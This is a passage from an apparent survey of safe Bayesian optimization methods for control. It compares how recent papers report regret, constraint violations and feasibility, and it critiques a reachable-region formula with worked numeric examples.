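Many experiments from 2025 and 2026 report the best value or the final performance alongside a measure of safety, without calculating regret. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) mainly reports the highest value found and the number of violations, using 100 simulated runs per experiment, all from the same baseline controller. Neither a Lipschitz-based method nor SafeOpt violated the constraints, and the standard version of the Lipschitz method found similar optima to SafeOpt. Even with no violations in 100 runs, the true risk of a violation could be as high as about 3 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence. The results also don't show how the methods would perform from a worse starting point.

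*Optimal Parameter Adaptation for Safety-Critical Control via Safe Barrier Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports the control cost alongside the share of feasible trials. In a swing-up task, the proposed method had the lowest cost, 19.22, and all its trials were feasible. Random search had a cost of 21.05, and 55 per cent of its trials were feasible. In a car-following task, the proposed method again had the lowest cost, but only 90 per cent of its trials were feasible, a difference between the tasks that the costs alone would not show.

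*Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) covers searches in which a person compares two results instead of scoring each one. It reports average performance and the average number of crashes after ten trials per dimension. Using crash feedback reduced crashes by up to 63 per cent and slightly improved performance.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* lets the user choose an acceptable violation rate, such as 1 per cent of trials. The algorithm widens its confidence intervals when violations exceed that rate. A run of 100 trials with one violation would meet the 1 per cent target but break the strict rule that every trial must be safe, so experiments need to report the two kinds of guarantee separately.

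*Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* defines f*_ε but plots the best value found. Its tests cover 15 simulated mobile networks with ten starting points each. The plots show the average and the middle half of the results, with values scaled from 0 to 1 using each network's known minimum and maximum. For antenna tilt, using data from similar antennas brought the search to its final level about seven trials sooner, which could save a week in a live network where each trial takes a day.

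The formula for the reachable region in that paper omits the distance term L·d(z, x). Taken literally, it makes the whole domain reachable as soon as one seed has a slack of ε. The optimum must still be safe under a separate requirement, so regret calculated from the printed formula would be measured against the best safe value anywhere in the domain. In the eleven-point example with ε = 0.1, that benchmark would be 5.0 instead of 3.4.

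*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) is one recent paper that reports regret, for choosing a controller in each episode under a limit on constraint costs. It adds up only the positive gaps, so a gain from breaking the constraint cannot cancel an earlier loss. It adds up violations in the same way and plots them separately. In the quadrotor test, the two baseline methods had lower regret at first, while they were exceeding the limit. By the end, the proposed method had the lowest regret, 57 against 94 and 88, and far smaller violations.

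Applying this rule to ε-safe regret in the eleven-point example raises the reckless search's total from −8.1 to 2.4. This is still below the careful search's 6.9, so the violation count is still needed. The rule also removes the credit for safe trials that beat the benchmark. At ε = 0.3, it raises the careful search's total from −1.5 to 1.5, even though that search never broke the constraint.
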